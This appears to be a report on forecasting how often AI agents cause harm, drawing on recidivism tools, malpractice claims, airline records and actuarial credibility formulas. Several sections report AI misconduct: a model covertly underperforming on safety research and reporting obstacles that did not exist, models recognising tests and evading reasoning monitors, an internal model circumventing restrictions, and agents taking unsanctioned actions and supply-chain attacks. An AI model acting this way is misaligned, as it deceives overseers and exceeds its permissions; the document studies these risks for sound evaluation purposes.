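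Better evidence comes from harms that leave a trace whether or not anyone was watching, such as an unauthorised payment on a bank statement. Suppose the firm gives its agent 3,000 low-value tasks without live supervision, then checks the accounts and finds nothing wrong. The consistent agent in the example would have a 94% chance of producing that result, and the one with a switch would have a 5% chance. The probability of a switch would fall from 5% to 0.3%, and the forecast from 6.9 to about 2.3. This works only if the agent doesn't expect the later check, because an agent that expects an audit is in effect still being observed.

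### Harms nobody detected

A record can also mislead when the system behaves the same way throughout, most simply because people missed some of the harm. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an example. OpenAI's researchers noticed that during AI safety research, Astra abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The company's monitors had not flagged this as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

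OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. Either way, a forecaster who counted only the monitors' flags would have missed the problem, which was not obvious in any single session but showed up when OpenAI compared the quality of matched work.

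Signs of poor detection include harms coming to light by accident or through complaints from outsiders, and two checks of the same work catching different events. As with incident databases, the true rate of harm events is the recorded rate divided by the share that people detect.

The firm can estimate that share by planting 50 fake unauthorised payments in a copy of its accounts. If its reviewers find 30, they detect about 60%. The agent's 400 clean tasks then provide as much evidence as 240 perfectly checked ones, and the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 7.5 to 12.5 harm events per 1,000 tasks.

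If there are real harms to count, two independent checks can also help estimate how many were missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 bad payments, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught a third of the first reviewer's cases, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 30. Together the reviewers found only 18. If some payments are hard for both reviewers to spot, even 30 will be too low.

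### Restrictions that no longer apply

A safeguard that blocks harmful actions also hides what the system would have done without it, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own monitoring. If an employee has to approve every payment an AI agent proposes during a trial, clean accounts may be due more to the employee's checks than to the agent's behaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents can behave very differently under looser conditions. It tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to measure what they can do. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. Its *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A company that keeps the filters on and blocks internet access shouldn't expect the same rate of such actions, but it can't rely on its agents'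 good record under those controls if it plans to relax them.

When employees must approve an agent's payments, the firm should check the log of blocked attempts. If employees rejected 8 unauthorised payments in 2,000 tasks, the agent caused no harm, but it attempted 4 harmful payments per 1,000 tasks. The firm should use that rate as its starting forecast for a version without approvals. The forecast could still be too low if the agent was more careful because it knew that someone would review each payment. If the firm kept no log, it should disregard the agent's record on unauthorised payments and start again from the reference class.

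### Failed systems missing from the sample

Developers and customers withdraw systems that misbehave, so the systems still in use look safer than the full set that was launched. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi discusses an internal OpenAI model that circumvented restrictions to complete its tasks. OpenAI then took it offline to build new safeguards. An average of only the models running while it was offline would have excluded the one with the worst problems.

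Suppose companies launch 100 agents, of which 90 cause 0.2 harm events per 1,000 tasks and 10 cause 5. The average is 0.68. A year later, customers have abandoned eight of the bad agents, and the average among the remaining 92 is 0.30. A forecaster who uses 0.30 for a newly launched agent will underestimate the risk by more than half. But 0.30 is the right figure for an agent that has survived a year of similar use.

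Good past behaviour is weak evidence when the forecaster chooses systems from those on sale today. The forecaster should instead start with every system launched in a given period, and count each one's tasks and harm events up to the day it was withdrawn.

Selection can also distort the record of a single agent. An agent that causes 5 harm events per 1,000 tasks has only a 13% chance of completing 400 tasks without one. But if its developer runs five 400-task trials, the chance that at least one has no harm events is 51%. The firm should ask how many trials there were and combine the results of all of them, including any that the developer stopped early.

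### New abilities and permissions

A clean record can also reflect a lack of ability, as with older models that couldn't carry out a break-in. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. If an older model seldom completes such an attack, the forecaster can't tell from its record alone whether it lacks the inclination or the skill.

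Rising scores on the skills needed to cause a harm are a sign that an older system's good record is becoming weaker evidence. The forecaster can check whether the older system ever tried to cause that harm and failed. Failed attempts show an inclination that a more capable successor could act on, so they belong in the forecast even though they harmed nobody.

New abilities can also invalidate an earlier estimate of the share of harm that people detect. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If monitors caught 60% of the older model's misconduct and catch 30% of the newer one's, the same number of flags would mean twice as much misconduct. A developer should therefore measure the detection rate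 again for each model.

Permissions are easier to track because the customer grants them. If the firm raises its agent's payment limit from $500 to $50,000, the trial still provides some evidence about how often the agent pays the wrong supplier, provided the larger invoices are similar. It provides no evidence about losses above $500, because the limit made them impossible. The firm could raise the limit in stages. At each stage, it could start a new count of large payments and have an employee approve them until there are enough to support a forecast.

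## How record-based and group-based predictions did in other fields

Forecasts about AI systems can be checked against only a few years of outcomes. Courts, hospitals and insurers have made similar forecasts about people for decades, and researchers have compared airlines' safety records for almost as long. These fields offer better evidence of how much a forecaster can learn from an individual's record, how much from the group they belong to, and whether experts improve on a simple formula.

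### Predicting reoffending

Courts and secure hospitals often use checklists to estimate how likely someone is to offend again. These typically combine the person's own history, such as past convictions, with facts that place the person in a group, such as age. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled tests of nine widely used tools of this kind. The tests covered 24,847 people in 13 countries, and 23.7% of them offended over an average of about four years.

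The tools for predicting violence ranked people moderately well. Given one person who later became violent and one who did not, the typical tool gave the violent person the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores that doctors use to predict heart disease do about as well, ranging from 57% to 86% across studies.

A low rating was more informative than a moderate or high one. In the typical sample, 32% of people later committed a violent offence. The figure was 41% among people rated moderate or high and 9% among those rated low. The tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who later committed a violent offence, but also to 64% of those who didn't.

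For a rarer harm, a high rating would be wrong even more often. If 1% of people went on to be violent, a tool with the same accuracy would flag 64% of everyone, and only 1.4% of those flagged would become violent. A buyer who screened AI agents with such a tool would reject most of the safe ones. A low rating would still be useful, because it would lower the estimated risk from 1% to about 0.2%.

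Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools can roughly sort people into groups but should not be the only basis for deciding whether to detain someone. Even the moderate results may overstate how well the tools work. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, cite later work that found signs of authorship bias in this literature and criticised developers who evaluated their own tools without disclosing their interest. There is the same reason to be cautious about AI companies' tests of their own models.

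A forecaster doesn't need an elaborate tool if a few facts provide most of the predictive power. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. It used data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 48% of the defendants within two years. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.4% of the defendants. A simple formula using seven facts was right for 66.6%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, although COMPAS uses about 130 more facts. A formula using only age and the number of past convictions was about as accurate, at 67% according to GCN (2018).

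None of these figures is impressive, since predicting that police would rearrest nobody would have been right 52% of the time. But the two-fact formula is a useful precedent for combining an individual's record with a reference class, because it uses the number of convictions as a short conduct record and age as the reference class. According to GCN, Farid thinks more sophisticated methods have hit a ceiling. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of newer methods, supports his view. It found an average ranking score of 74%, close to the 72% from a decade earlier, and little difference between simple and complex models.

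All the models in the Florida comparison predict rearrest, which isn't the same as reoffending. Police never solve some crimes, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. An accurate forecast of the recorded rate can therefore be a poor forecast of the true rate, as it can when reviewers miss harm events.

### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of people's behaviour with a formula's, and found almost none in which the clinicians did better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how they ran the analysis, the formula clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, so the case for formulas is strong partly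 because they cost little to use and rarely do worse.

Dressel and Farid's study seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of the Florida defendants and predict which ones police would rearrest. The participants, who had little or no expertise, were right 62% of the time, only slightly less often than COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Each description contained only a few facts, nearly all of them relevant. The volunteers learned after every prediction whether they had been right, whereas a judge may wait years to find out or never hear. And almost half of the defendants were rearrested, so a volunteer who ignored the base rate and guessed around 50% would not go far wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment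 with 645 people and varied these conditions. In the Florida data, the share of correct predictions was:

| What people had to predict | Base rate | COMPAS | People told the result each time | People not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest for any crime | 48% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

People did badly on violent crime because they overestimated how common it would be, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than a forecaster would get by predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If 99% of agents are harmless, a test that labels every agent harmless is 99% accurate, so a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is not evidence that the test can detect harmful agents.

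Comparing how well each method ranks people by risk is fairer. In a set of cases from a southwestern state, 9% of people returned to prison. Volunteers read a description of each person with ten additional facts, such as work history and drug use. The half they considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. An existing checklist reached 74%, and the researchers' own formula reached 80%. The additional facts improved the formula's ranking but made little difference to the volunteers'.

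The volunteers were not judges or psychologists, so this experiment can't show how professionals would do. Some evidence about professionals comes from Fazel and colleagues, who found that tools that calculate a score did no better than tools in which a professional considers a fixed list of factors and then decides on a rating. Much of the tools' benefit may therefore come from making people consider the same relevant facts every time. A firm without enough data to fit a formula could do this for AI agents by having each reviewer record the agent's permissions, exposure, past harm events and latest change before giving a number.

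Formulas also leave out facts too unusual to appear in the data. Imrey and Dawid doubt that many people would insist on ignoring a physical incapacity when predicting whether someone will be violent. For an AI agent, such a fact might be that its developer replaced the weights last night, or that it no longer has access to payments. The risk in allowing such exceptions is that people will find too many, as Kahneman and Tversky observed of people who know a case closely. A forecaster who overrides a formula should write down the reason and later check whether the overrides helped.

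### Doctors with repeated malpractice claims

Medicine has a record that resembles a list of AI incidents. Insurers that pay a malpractice claim for an American doctor normally have to report the payment to a national data bank. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) analysed 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. It found that 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims (PSNet, 2017).

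Luck partly explains why 1% of doctors account for about a third of paid claims. Most doctors have no paid claims in a decade, so anyone with two is in the top 1%. If 900,000 doctors were all equally likely to have a claim, the unluckiest 1% would still account for about 17% of claims. The observed share is nearly double that, which is good evidence that doctors' risks differ, though by less than the raw share suggests. The same calculation would be a sensible first step for anyone who finds that a few AI products account for most reported incidents.

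Malpractice claims also recur. The Hospitalist reports that doctors with two paid claims had 1.97 times the risk of another compared with doctors who had one. A doctor's specialty was about as informative, since neurosurgeons had 2.32 times the risk of doctors in internal medicine. Neurosurgeons aren't necessarily more careless, because their operations are more dangerous and their mistakes cost more. An AI agent that handles payments may likewise have a worse record than an equally reliable one that drafts emails.

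Doctors often say that a single claim is bad luck. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (2023) describes this argument and another explanation for repeated claims, that lawyers are more willing to sue a doctor who is known to have paid before. In that case, one paid claim would make further claims more likely, even if the doctor's work was no worse than anyone else's. The same could happen to AI developers, because journalists and researchers look harder at a company after its first scandal. A clean record can also mislead. Studdert's data cover only paid claims, and some payments never reach the data bank, so a doctor with no recorded claims may have harmed patients who never sued.

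### Drivers with one crash

Car insurers charge drivers more after a crash or a speeding ticket, and also set prices partly by age and where the driver lives. Both kinds of evidence help an insurer, even when neither reveals much about how any one driver will do in the next year.

Suppose that half of 10,000 drivers average 3 crashes per 100 drivers a year and the other half average 9. Over three years, 1,613 of them have at least one crash, and 73% of these belong to the riskier half. In the fourth year, we should expect the following:

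| Record over three years | Drivers | Crashes expected next year | Crashes per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one crash | 1,613 | 119 | 7.4 |
| No crash | 8,387 | 481 | 5.7 |

Drivers with a past crash are about 30% more likely to crash than drivers without one. But 93% of the drivers with a past crash will get through the next year safely, and taking them all off the road would prevent only one crash in five, because drivers with clean records will cause the rest. If crashes are independent, the insurer can still predict the total quite well, at between about 550 and 650 crashes.

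Traffic violations can help predict crashes because they are more common. If the riskier half of drivers get 30 tickets per 100 drivers a year and the safer half get 10, drivers with at least two tickets in three years will average 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers in the next year. In this example, two tickets predict a higher crash rate than one crash does. For an AI agent, blocked attempts and small errors could be used the same way, if the agents that make them are also the ones that cause serious harm. A forecaster would have to check this, because the example assumes that the drivers who get more tickets also crash more.

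### Airlines and their safety records

The closest precedent for a developer's reputation is an airline's. Passengers can't inspect the maintenance or the pilots' training, so they judge an airline by its name and the past crashes they remember. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, spent decades studying whether this makes sense.

In *Airline Safety* (1979), Barnett and two colleagues compared the fatal accidents of 58 major airlines. The differences among the 18 main American domestic carriers were smaller than chance would be expected to produce, and they saw no real basis for calling any of them especially safe or dangerous. The differences among the 40 international airlines were large and statistically significant. Large airlines from "Westernized" countries were generally safer than most airlines from Latin America, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

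The American result doesn't prove that all the carriers were equally safe, since crashes were too rare to tell. Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong?*, discussed an attempt to grade airlines anyway. A travellers' association gave each one a score:

score = 100 − 10,000 × (fatal crashes in ten years / thousands of flights)

A score of at least 90 earned an A, and anything below 60 was an F. A small airline with 200,000 flights in ten years would score 100 with no fatal crash and 50 with one. If the typical risk is one fatal crash in 2 million flights, an airline of this size with that risk has about a 10% chance of getting an F through bad luck, while one ten times as dangerous has a 37% chance of a perfect score. An airline with a million flights could have a fatal crash and keep its A.

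In later slides, Barnett looked at seven American carriers from 1983 to 2002. Together they had 6.4 "full-crash equivalents", a measure that counts a crash killing half the passengers as half a crash. The risk of death was about 1 in 13 million per flight. If six crashes fall at random on seven equally safe airlines of the same size, on average nearly three airlines will have none, and there is a 29% chance that at least one will have three or more. People would probably take three or more crashes as proof of bad management.

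An airline's safety can depend as much on where it flies as on who runs it. Barnett and Wang (2000) calculated in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. But in some regions the risk was higher for every airline that flew there, whatever its home country. Similarly, a good developer's agent might cause more harm when used by a customer with poor security, so a forecaster should be careful about applying a developer's record to very different customers.

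Records also go out of date. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) quotes Barnett as saying that the risk in today's higher-risk countries is roughly what it was in the safest countries 40 or 50 years ago. A passenger who relied on the old rate for the safest group would overestimate that group's risk today, though the ranking of the groups would still be useful. Chatbots seem to improve much faster on some harms, as Google's models did on hijacking within a year.

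### Whether group statistics apply to one individual

A defendant's lawyer may object that a statistic about other people gives no precise information about the client. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made this objection mathematically, and their argument alarmed many people who assess offenders. They used data on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a checklist that sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people (35%) had committed another violent offence.

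Because the sample of 116 people is fairly small, the true rate for this category could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 44%. Hart and colleagues accepted that range for the group, but calculated a range of 3% to 91% for a single member. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless."

Douglas Mossman and Thomas Sellke criticised the formula in 2007, and the creators of the tool defended it in 2008. Hart and colleagues partly conceded one point but kept their conclusion, and later tried a different formula. Imrey and Dawid examined the mathematics in detail and found both calculations invalid.

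The range from 3% to 91% comes from a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, with the sample size changed from 116 to 1. Imrey and Dawid point out that this describes a sample of one person with a reoffending rate of 35%. No such sample can exist, so the result has no statistical meaning. The formula is also unreliable for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, the "95%" range it gives for a sample of one contains that value only 80% of the time. The later calculation applied a formula meant for continuous measurements to an event that either happens or doesn't.

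A more basic problem would remain with any formula. Imagine a group in which everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending, and another in which 60% of the people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If we follow each person once, the two groups produce exactly the same pattern of results. In a sample of two people from either group, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. The general rule, for a group with an average risk of R whose members each have their own risk p, is

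R × (1 − R) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variation in outcomes, which we can observe. The first term on the right is the variation due to luck, and the second is the variation due to real differences between people. In the first group the terms are 0.24 and 0, and in the second they are 0 and 0.24. With one outcome per person, we can estimate only the total, however many people we follow. So the group data can't show that individual risks lie between 3% and 91%, or in any other range.

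Repeated observation can distinguish the two groups. If we could watch ten people from each group on five occasions, each person in the second group would behave the same way all five times, while each person in the first would have only about a 9% chance of doing so. It would be unacceptable to measure violence this way, because offenders would need repeated chances to commit it, but doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraine from past attacks.

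Imrey and Dawid argue that Hart and colleagues' calculations give no reason to reject group statistics. This seems right. A court that can distinguish people with a 10% risk from those with a 60% risk can prevent more violence while detaining fewer people needlessly, even if it never learns anyone's exact risk. Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use tools based on such statistics. They accept that a tool built on a small sample can be imprecise, that two tools may disagree about the same person, and that a tool may fail in a different community or become outdated.

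### Uncertainty about a rate and about an outcome

Much of the dispute comes from confusing how well we know a rate with how well we can predict an individual outcome. We know that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails, but that doesn't help us predict the next toss.

More data reduce uncertainty about a group's reoffending rate. In one study of sex offenders, 14 of 107 people in the lowest-scoring category (13%) reoffended, which gives a plausible range of 8% to 21% for the true rate. With 13,000 reoffenders out of 100,000, the range would shrink to between 12.8% and 13.2%. But the forecast for each person in that category would still be 13%, and the extra data wouldn't show which of them will reoffend.

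Even if the firm knew that its agent's harm rate was exactly 0.3 per 1,000 tasks, it could not tell whether a given year of 1,000 tasks would include a harm event. The chance of at least one would be 26%, and neither an incident nor a year without one would prove that forecast right or wrong. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms could make a more useful forecast, but only because it covers many firms at once. It could expect about 260 of them to have an incident and, if the incidents were independent, be fairly confident of a number between 230 and 290.

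If the firm is mainly unsure about the rate, it can buy a longer trial or ask for more data. If it already knows the rate well and can't afford the outcome, more testing is a waste of money, and it needs a payment limit, an employee who approves large payments, or insurance.

### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

Individual records predicted best where events were fairly common and the individual changed slowly. A person with many convictions, for example, has a record with several observations and is still much the same person. Group membership predicted best where events were rare and members shared a cause of risk, such as the dangerous operations that neurosurgeons perform. For an AI agent, this suggests using its own record to predict errors it makes every week and its class to predict harms that may never occur in a trial. For events between those extremes, forecasters should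 use both, though neither is likely to identify the next harmful agent with much certainty.

A developer can run the same AI model on the same task 10,000 times, in a sealed copy of a payment system, and observe how often it misbehaves. Imrey and Dawid say courts can't have repeated observations like these, which gives forecasters of AI risk a large advantage. A forecaster can find out whether a class contains many slightly risky agents or a few very dangerous ones, and has reason to give an agent's own record more weight than a court could give a defendant's.

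Other differences reduce that weight. Convictions record what a defendant did in ordinary life, usually while trying not to be caught, but much of an agent's record comes from tests it may recognise as tests. A developer can replace an agent's model weights overnight, while a doctor's habits last for years. Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes, while different doctors' mistakes are mostly independent.

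The airline evidence needs the most careful interpretation, because it could suggest that a company's name never matters. American airlines are alike partly because they buy similar aircraft, follow the same federal safety rules and learn from the same public accident investigations. AI developers share much less. In Gray Swan's tests, the average cheating rate for each developer's models ranged from about 1% to 30%, a far wider spread than Barnett found among American carriers. International airlines are probably a better comparison because they operated under different governments and standards, and there were real differences in safety among them.

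Those cheating rates come from thousands of minor offences, whereas Barnett was counting fatal crashes. Anyone ranking AI developers by their catastrophes would have the same difficulty he had with seven airlines and six crashes. A developer that has had no disaster may be safe, or it may just be small or lucky. The aviation regulator faced the same problem when it asked Barnett to assess "the health of an airline from the perspective of safety", because fatal accidents were the natural measure but were too rare to rely on. Failed tests, blocked attempts and minor harm are more frequent for AI developers, but nobody has yet shown how well they predict the worst outcomes.

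## Combining class, developer and record in one estimate

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have long combined a client's own claims with the average for similar clients in a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that rests on the client's own record. It grows with n, the exposure in that record:

Z = n / (n + K)

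K is the amount of exposure at which the client's own record and the group count equally. For AI agents,

K = chance variation within a system / true variation between systems

The numerator measures how much one agent's results would fluctuate over a unit of exposure even if the agent never changed. The denominator measures how much agents differ in their true risk. K is small when some agents are far more dangerous than others, so even a short record is informative. If all agents are about equally safe, the differences between their records are mostly luck and K is large.

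American actuaries used formulas like this successfully for decades before the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave a general proof in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967). He showed that, among all estimates that add a fixed amount to a fixed multiple of the client's own rate, this one has the smallest expected squared error. The proof holds for any distribution of risks, but it assumes that each client's risk stays the same over time. Bühlmann also wanted the estimates to be calibrated, so that clients with the same record would, as a group, pay for their own future claims.

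### A worked example

Suppose a bank wants to forecast unauthorised payments above $10,000. These are rarer than the small firm's $100 mistakes, so the bank counts them per 100,000 tasks. Agents of this kind cause 4 on average. The bank's own agent has caused one in 75,000 tasks, or 1.33 per 100,000.

To find K, the bank needs to know how much agents differ as well as their average. Actuaries often use the gamma-Poisson model, which treats each agent's harm events as independent and describes the spread of rates across agents with a flexible curve, the gamma distribution. Two numbers, a and b, set the shape of that curve. The average rate is a/b, and after some experience with one agent,

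estimate = (a + events) / (b + exposure)

The forecaster therefore treats the class as an imaginary record of *a* events over *b* units of exposure and adds it to the real record. For the bank, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, or one imaginary event in 25,000 tasks. Adding the real record of one event in 75,000 tasks gives (1 + 1) / (0.25 + 0.75), or 2.0 per 100,000. The credibility formula gives the same answer because *K* equals *b* in this model. *Z* is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, and the estimate is 0.75 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.0.

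The bank can work out a and b from the harm rates of past agents. It divides their mean by their variance (the average squared difference from the mean) to get b, then multiplies b by the mean to get a. A mean of 4 and a variance of 16 give the figures above. The variance should be that of the true rates, so the bank must first subtract the part of the observed variance that is due to chance.

An estimate of 2.0 from so little evidence is rough, and there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.4 and 4.7. The model also gives the chance of a clean future:

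chance of no events = ((b + exposure) / (b + exposure + future exposure))^(a + events)

If the bank plans another 20,000 tasks, the chance of no event is (1 / 1.2)², or 69%, so the chance of at least one is 31%. With a = 1, b = 0 and a clean record, the formula becomes Littlewood and Strigini's t / (t + s), which gave pessimistic forecasts because their class contained no information.

The bank may know something about the developer too. It can then replace the class's a and b with figures for the developer's systems:

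| Starting point | No record yet | 1 event in 75,000 tasks | 10 events in 750,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class (a = 1, b = 0.25) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.42 |
| A good developer (a = 2, b = 1) | 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| A poor developer (a = 2, b = 0.25) | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.55 |

The developer's reputation affects the estimate most when the agent's record is short. Before either agent has done any work, the estimated risk is four times as high for the agent whose developer has a poor reputation as for the one whose developer has a good reputation. If the two agents then have identical records, the ratio falls to 1.75 after 75,000 tasks and to 1.1 after 750,000.

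That is a reason to ignore reputation eventually, but only if the agent stays the same for long enough. A developer that retrains its model every ten weeks keeps moving its customers back towards the first column. If the bank's agent does 75,000 tasks between updates, the developer's reputation will always matter.

The small firm's 400 clean tasks also get little weight. If harm rates among agents in its class vary by the same proportion around their average of 0.3 harm events per 1,000 tasks, then K is about 3,300 tasks and Z is 11%. The clean trial lowers the estimate for the firm only from 0.30 to 0.27.

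### What pooling gains, and whom it misjudges

Efron and Morris (1975) ran a well-known test of this kind of estimate on baseball data in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used 18 players' batting averages (the share of official attempts that produce a hit) after each player's first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Their method, a close relative of the credibility formula, used the spread of the 18 averages to give each player's own record a weight of 21% and the group average a weight of 79%.

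Statisticians call this pull towards the group average "shrinkage". It cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, and it brought the estimates closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

Shrinkage can misjudge exceptional individuals. Efron and Morris deliberately included the outstanding hitter Roberto Clemente as a hard case. He hit 40.0% at first, shrinkage lowered his estimate to 29.0%, and he went on to hit 34.6%. The risk from an exceptionally dangerous AI agent would be underestimated in the same way, because shrinkage would move its estimate down towards the average.

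Their remedy is to limit how far an estimate can move from the individual's own record. One limit put Clemente's estimate at 33.4% and reduced the total error for all 18 players to about 4.5. A tighter limit put his estimate at 35.1% but raised the total error to about 5.8, so protecting the exceptions can add more error than it removes. A forecaster of AI harm could limit only downward moves in estimated risk, since overlooking a dangerous agent usually does more harm than checking a safe one twice.

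Shrinkage also changes rankings when some records are longer than others. Efron and Morris applied a version of the method to the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate also had the least reliable measurement, and it fell to twelfth place after shrinkage. Suppose one agent in the bank's class has one event in 5,000 tasks, or 20 per 100,000, and another has 12 events in 100,000 tasks. The first has the worse raw rate, but the combined estimates are 6.7 and 10.4 per 100,000, so the bank should worry more about the second.

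### Class, developer and system

Clemente's earlier seasons would have put him in a better group than the average player. A developer can play the same part for an AI agent, as a level between the class and the system. The forecaster applies the formula twice:

developer estimate = Z₁ × rate of the developer's earlier systems + (1 − Z₁) × class rate

system estimate = Z₂ × system's own rate + (1 − Z₂) × developer estimate

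Actuaries call this approach hierarchical credibility. Esbjörn Ohlsson, of Stockholm University and a Swedish insurer, used it to classify car models for motor insurance. Each car model belongs to a make, much as an AI agent belongs to a developer.

In the bank's class, the true rates have a variance of 16. Suppose that half of this lies between developers and half between agents from the same developer, which is not far from the rough split in Gray Swan's cheating rates. The developer's earlier agents averaged 8 harm events per 100,000 tasks, and each had a record long enough to measure its rate well. The new agent again has one event in 75,000 tasks:

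| Earlier agents from this developer | Z₁ | Developer estimate | Z₂ | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 0.52 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 7.6 | 0.46 | 4.7 |

With three earlier agents, the remaining variance is 10, made up of 8 for differences among the developer's agents and 2 for uncertainty about the developer's average. K is the developer estimate divided by that variance, 7 / 10 = 0.7, and Z₂ is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.7) = 0.52. The final estimate of 4.1 is higher than the 3.0 for the poor developer above because here the developer's agents resemble one another more closely, so its history is a better guide to the next agent.

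Z₁ depends on how many systems the developer has released, and extra tasks by the same system hardly raise it. If a company has released only one earlier agent, a billion tasks by that agent show precisely how it behaves, but it is still only one example of the company's agents.

The fullest recent application is to driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million Waymo miles in four American metropolitan areas. Its model has levels for the city and the software version, because each release can change the risk. In a simpler calculation from city totals, Z, the weight given to a city's own record, ranged from 0.12 in Austin, with 7 million miles, to 0.46 in Phoenix, with 47 million. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its combined estimate was 6.12,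 close to the overall rate of 5.59.

Those weights are surprisingly low for such long records, and imply a K of about 56 million miles. If chance were the only source of variation within a city, Austin's weight would be about 0.9. Jang instead measured how much each city's crash rates differed between software versions and quarters, and those differences also reflect real changes in the cars and their surroundings. Waymo doesn't publish mileage for each version, so errors in dividing up the miles may have inflated this variation. Even so, the low weights suggest that a long record of a changing system can deserve less trust than its length implies.

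Jang's forecasts for new cities are harder to accept. The median forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, although the model treats Boston as very similar to San Francisco, where the rate was 6.98. The lowest rate among the four existing cities was 2.90. Jang does not explain the gap, and an insurer should want an explanation before using the forecast to set a price.

Most insurers of AI agents haven't reached this stage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning that older cyber and liability policies may cover it although nobody has priced it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

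*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what the customer stands to lose. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulated insurer starts from recent average losses in the customer's industry and adjusts for the AI vendor and for the customer's dependence on AI. An insurer could combine the two approaches with a credibility weight, giving more weight to the industry and vendor for a new customer and to observed behaviour later.

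### Few developers and guessed starting points

The formula's accuracy depends on K, which a forecaster can't estimate well from only a few developers. If the true variance between developers is 8, an estimate from four developers could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 25, even if the forecaster knows each developer's average exactly and the averages follow a bell curve. For a developer with three earlier agents, Z₁ could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.90. With twelve developers, the variance estimate would usually fall between 3 and 16.

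Jang ran into the same limit with four cities. A model that let cities differ predicted a left-out city far better than one that gave every city the same rate. But an elaborate measure of how similar the cities were gave no clear improvement over treating them all as equally similar. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting a benefit reliably would take about twelve cities. AI forecasters have perhaps a dozen major developers to compare, so they should also distrust elaborate adjustments for which companies resemble each other.

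A forecaster without enough data has to guess a and b, and the guess matters most when the record is clean. Suppose that the bank's agent had caused no harm events in its 75,000 tasks. With a class average of 4, the estimate could be:

| How much agents in the class differ | a | b | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enormously | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A lot | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| A little | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |

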